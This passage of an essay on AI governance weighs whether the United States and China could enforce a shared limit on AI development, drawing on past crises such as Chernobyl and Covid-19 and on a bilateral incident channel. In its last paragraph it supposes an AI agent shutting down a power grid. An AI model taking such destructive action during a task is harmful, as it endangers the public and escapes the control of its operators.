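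The United States and China are therefore the best candidates to put pressure on each other. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend some of their newest trade restrictions. Each can clearly do economic damage that the other takes seriously. They have used this power to bargain over trade, but neither has offered to use it to enforce a limit on AI.

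### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. Some earlier agreements followed crises. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours.

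In both cases, the crisis made governments willing to sign rules that others had largely worked out beforehand. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. If Harack and colleagues are right that verifying a cap would take five years of preparation, nothing comparable would be ready for an AI crisis in 2027.

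Even an enormous crisis may not be enough to make the United States and China enforce a shared limit. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but governments took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement. The United States stayed out of it, and the agreement gives the World Health Organization no power to dictate national policy. The pandemic also worsened relations between the United States and China, which traded accusations about its origin.

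The attack on Hugging Face does not settle the question either. The two governments agreed to set up the incident channel about two months after the attack, but they had already decided in May to hold talks, without a disaster to prompt them. The attack did not lead them to agree on a limit on development.

Governments will draw different lessons from a crisis depending on whom they blame. When Bessent talks about attacks with Chinese models, he concludes that American developers must stay at the frontier. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and officials mistook the shutdown for a foreign attack, they would have a reason to speed up AI development. They would then have to be convinced through the incident channel, probably within hours, that the shutdown was an accident.
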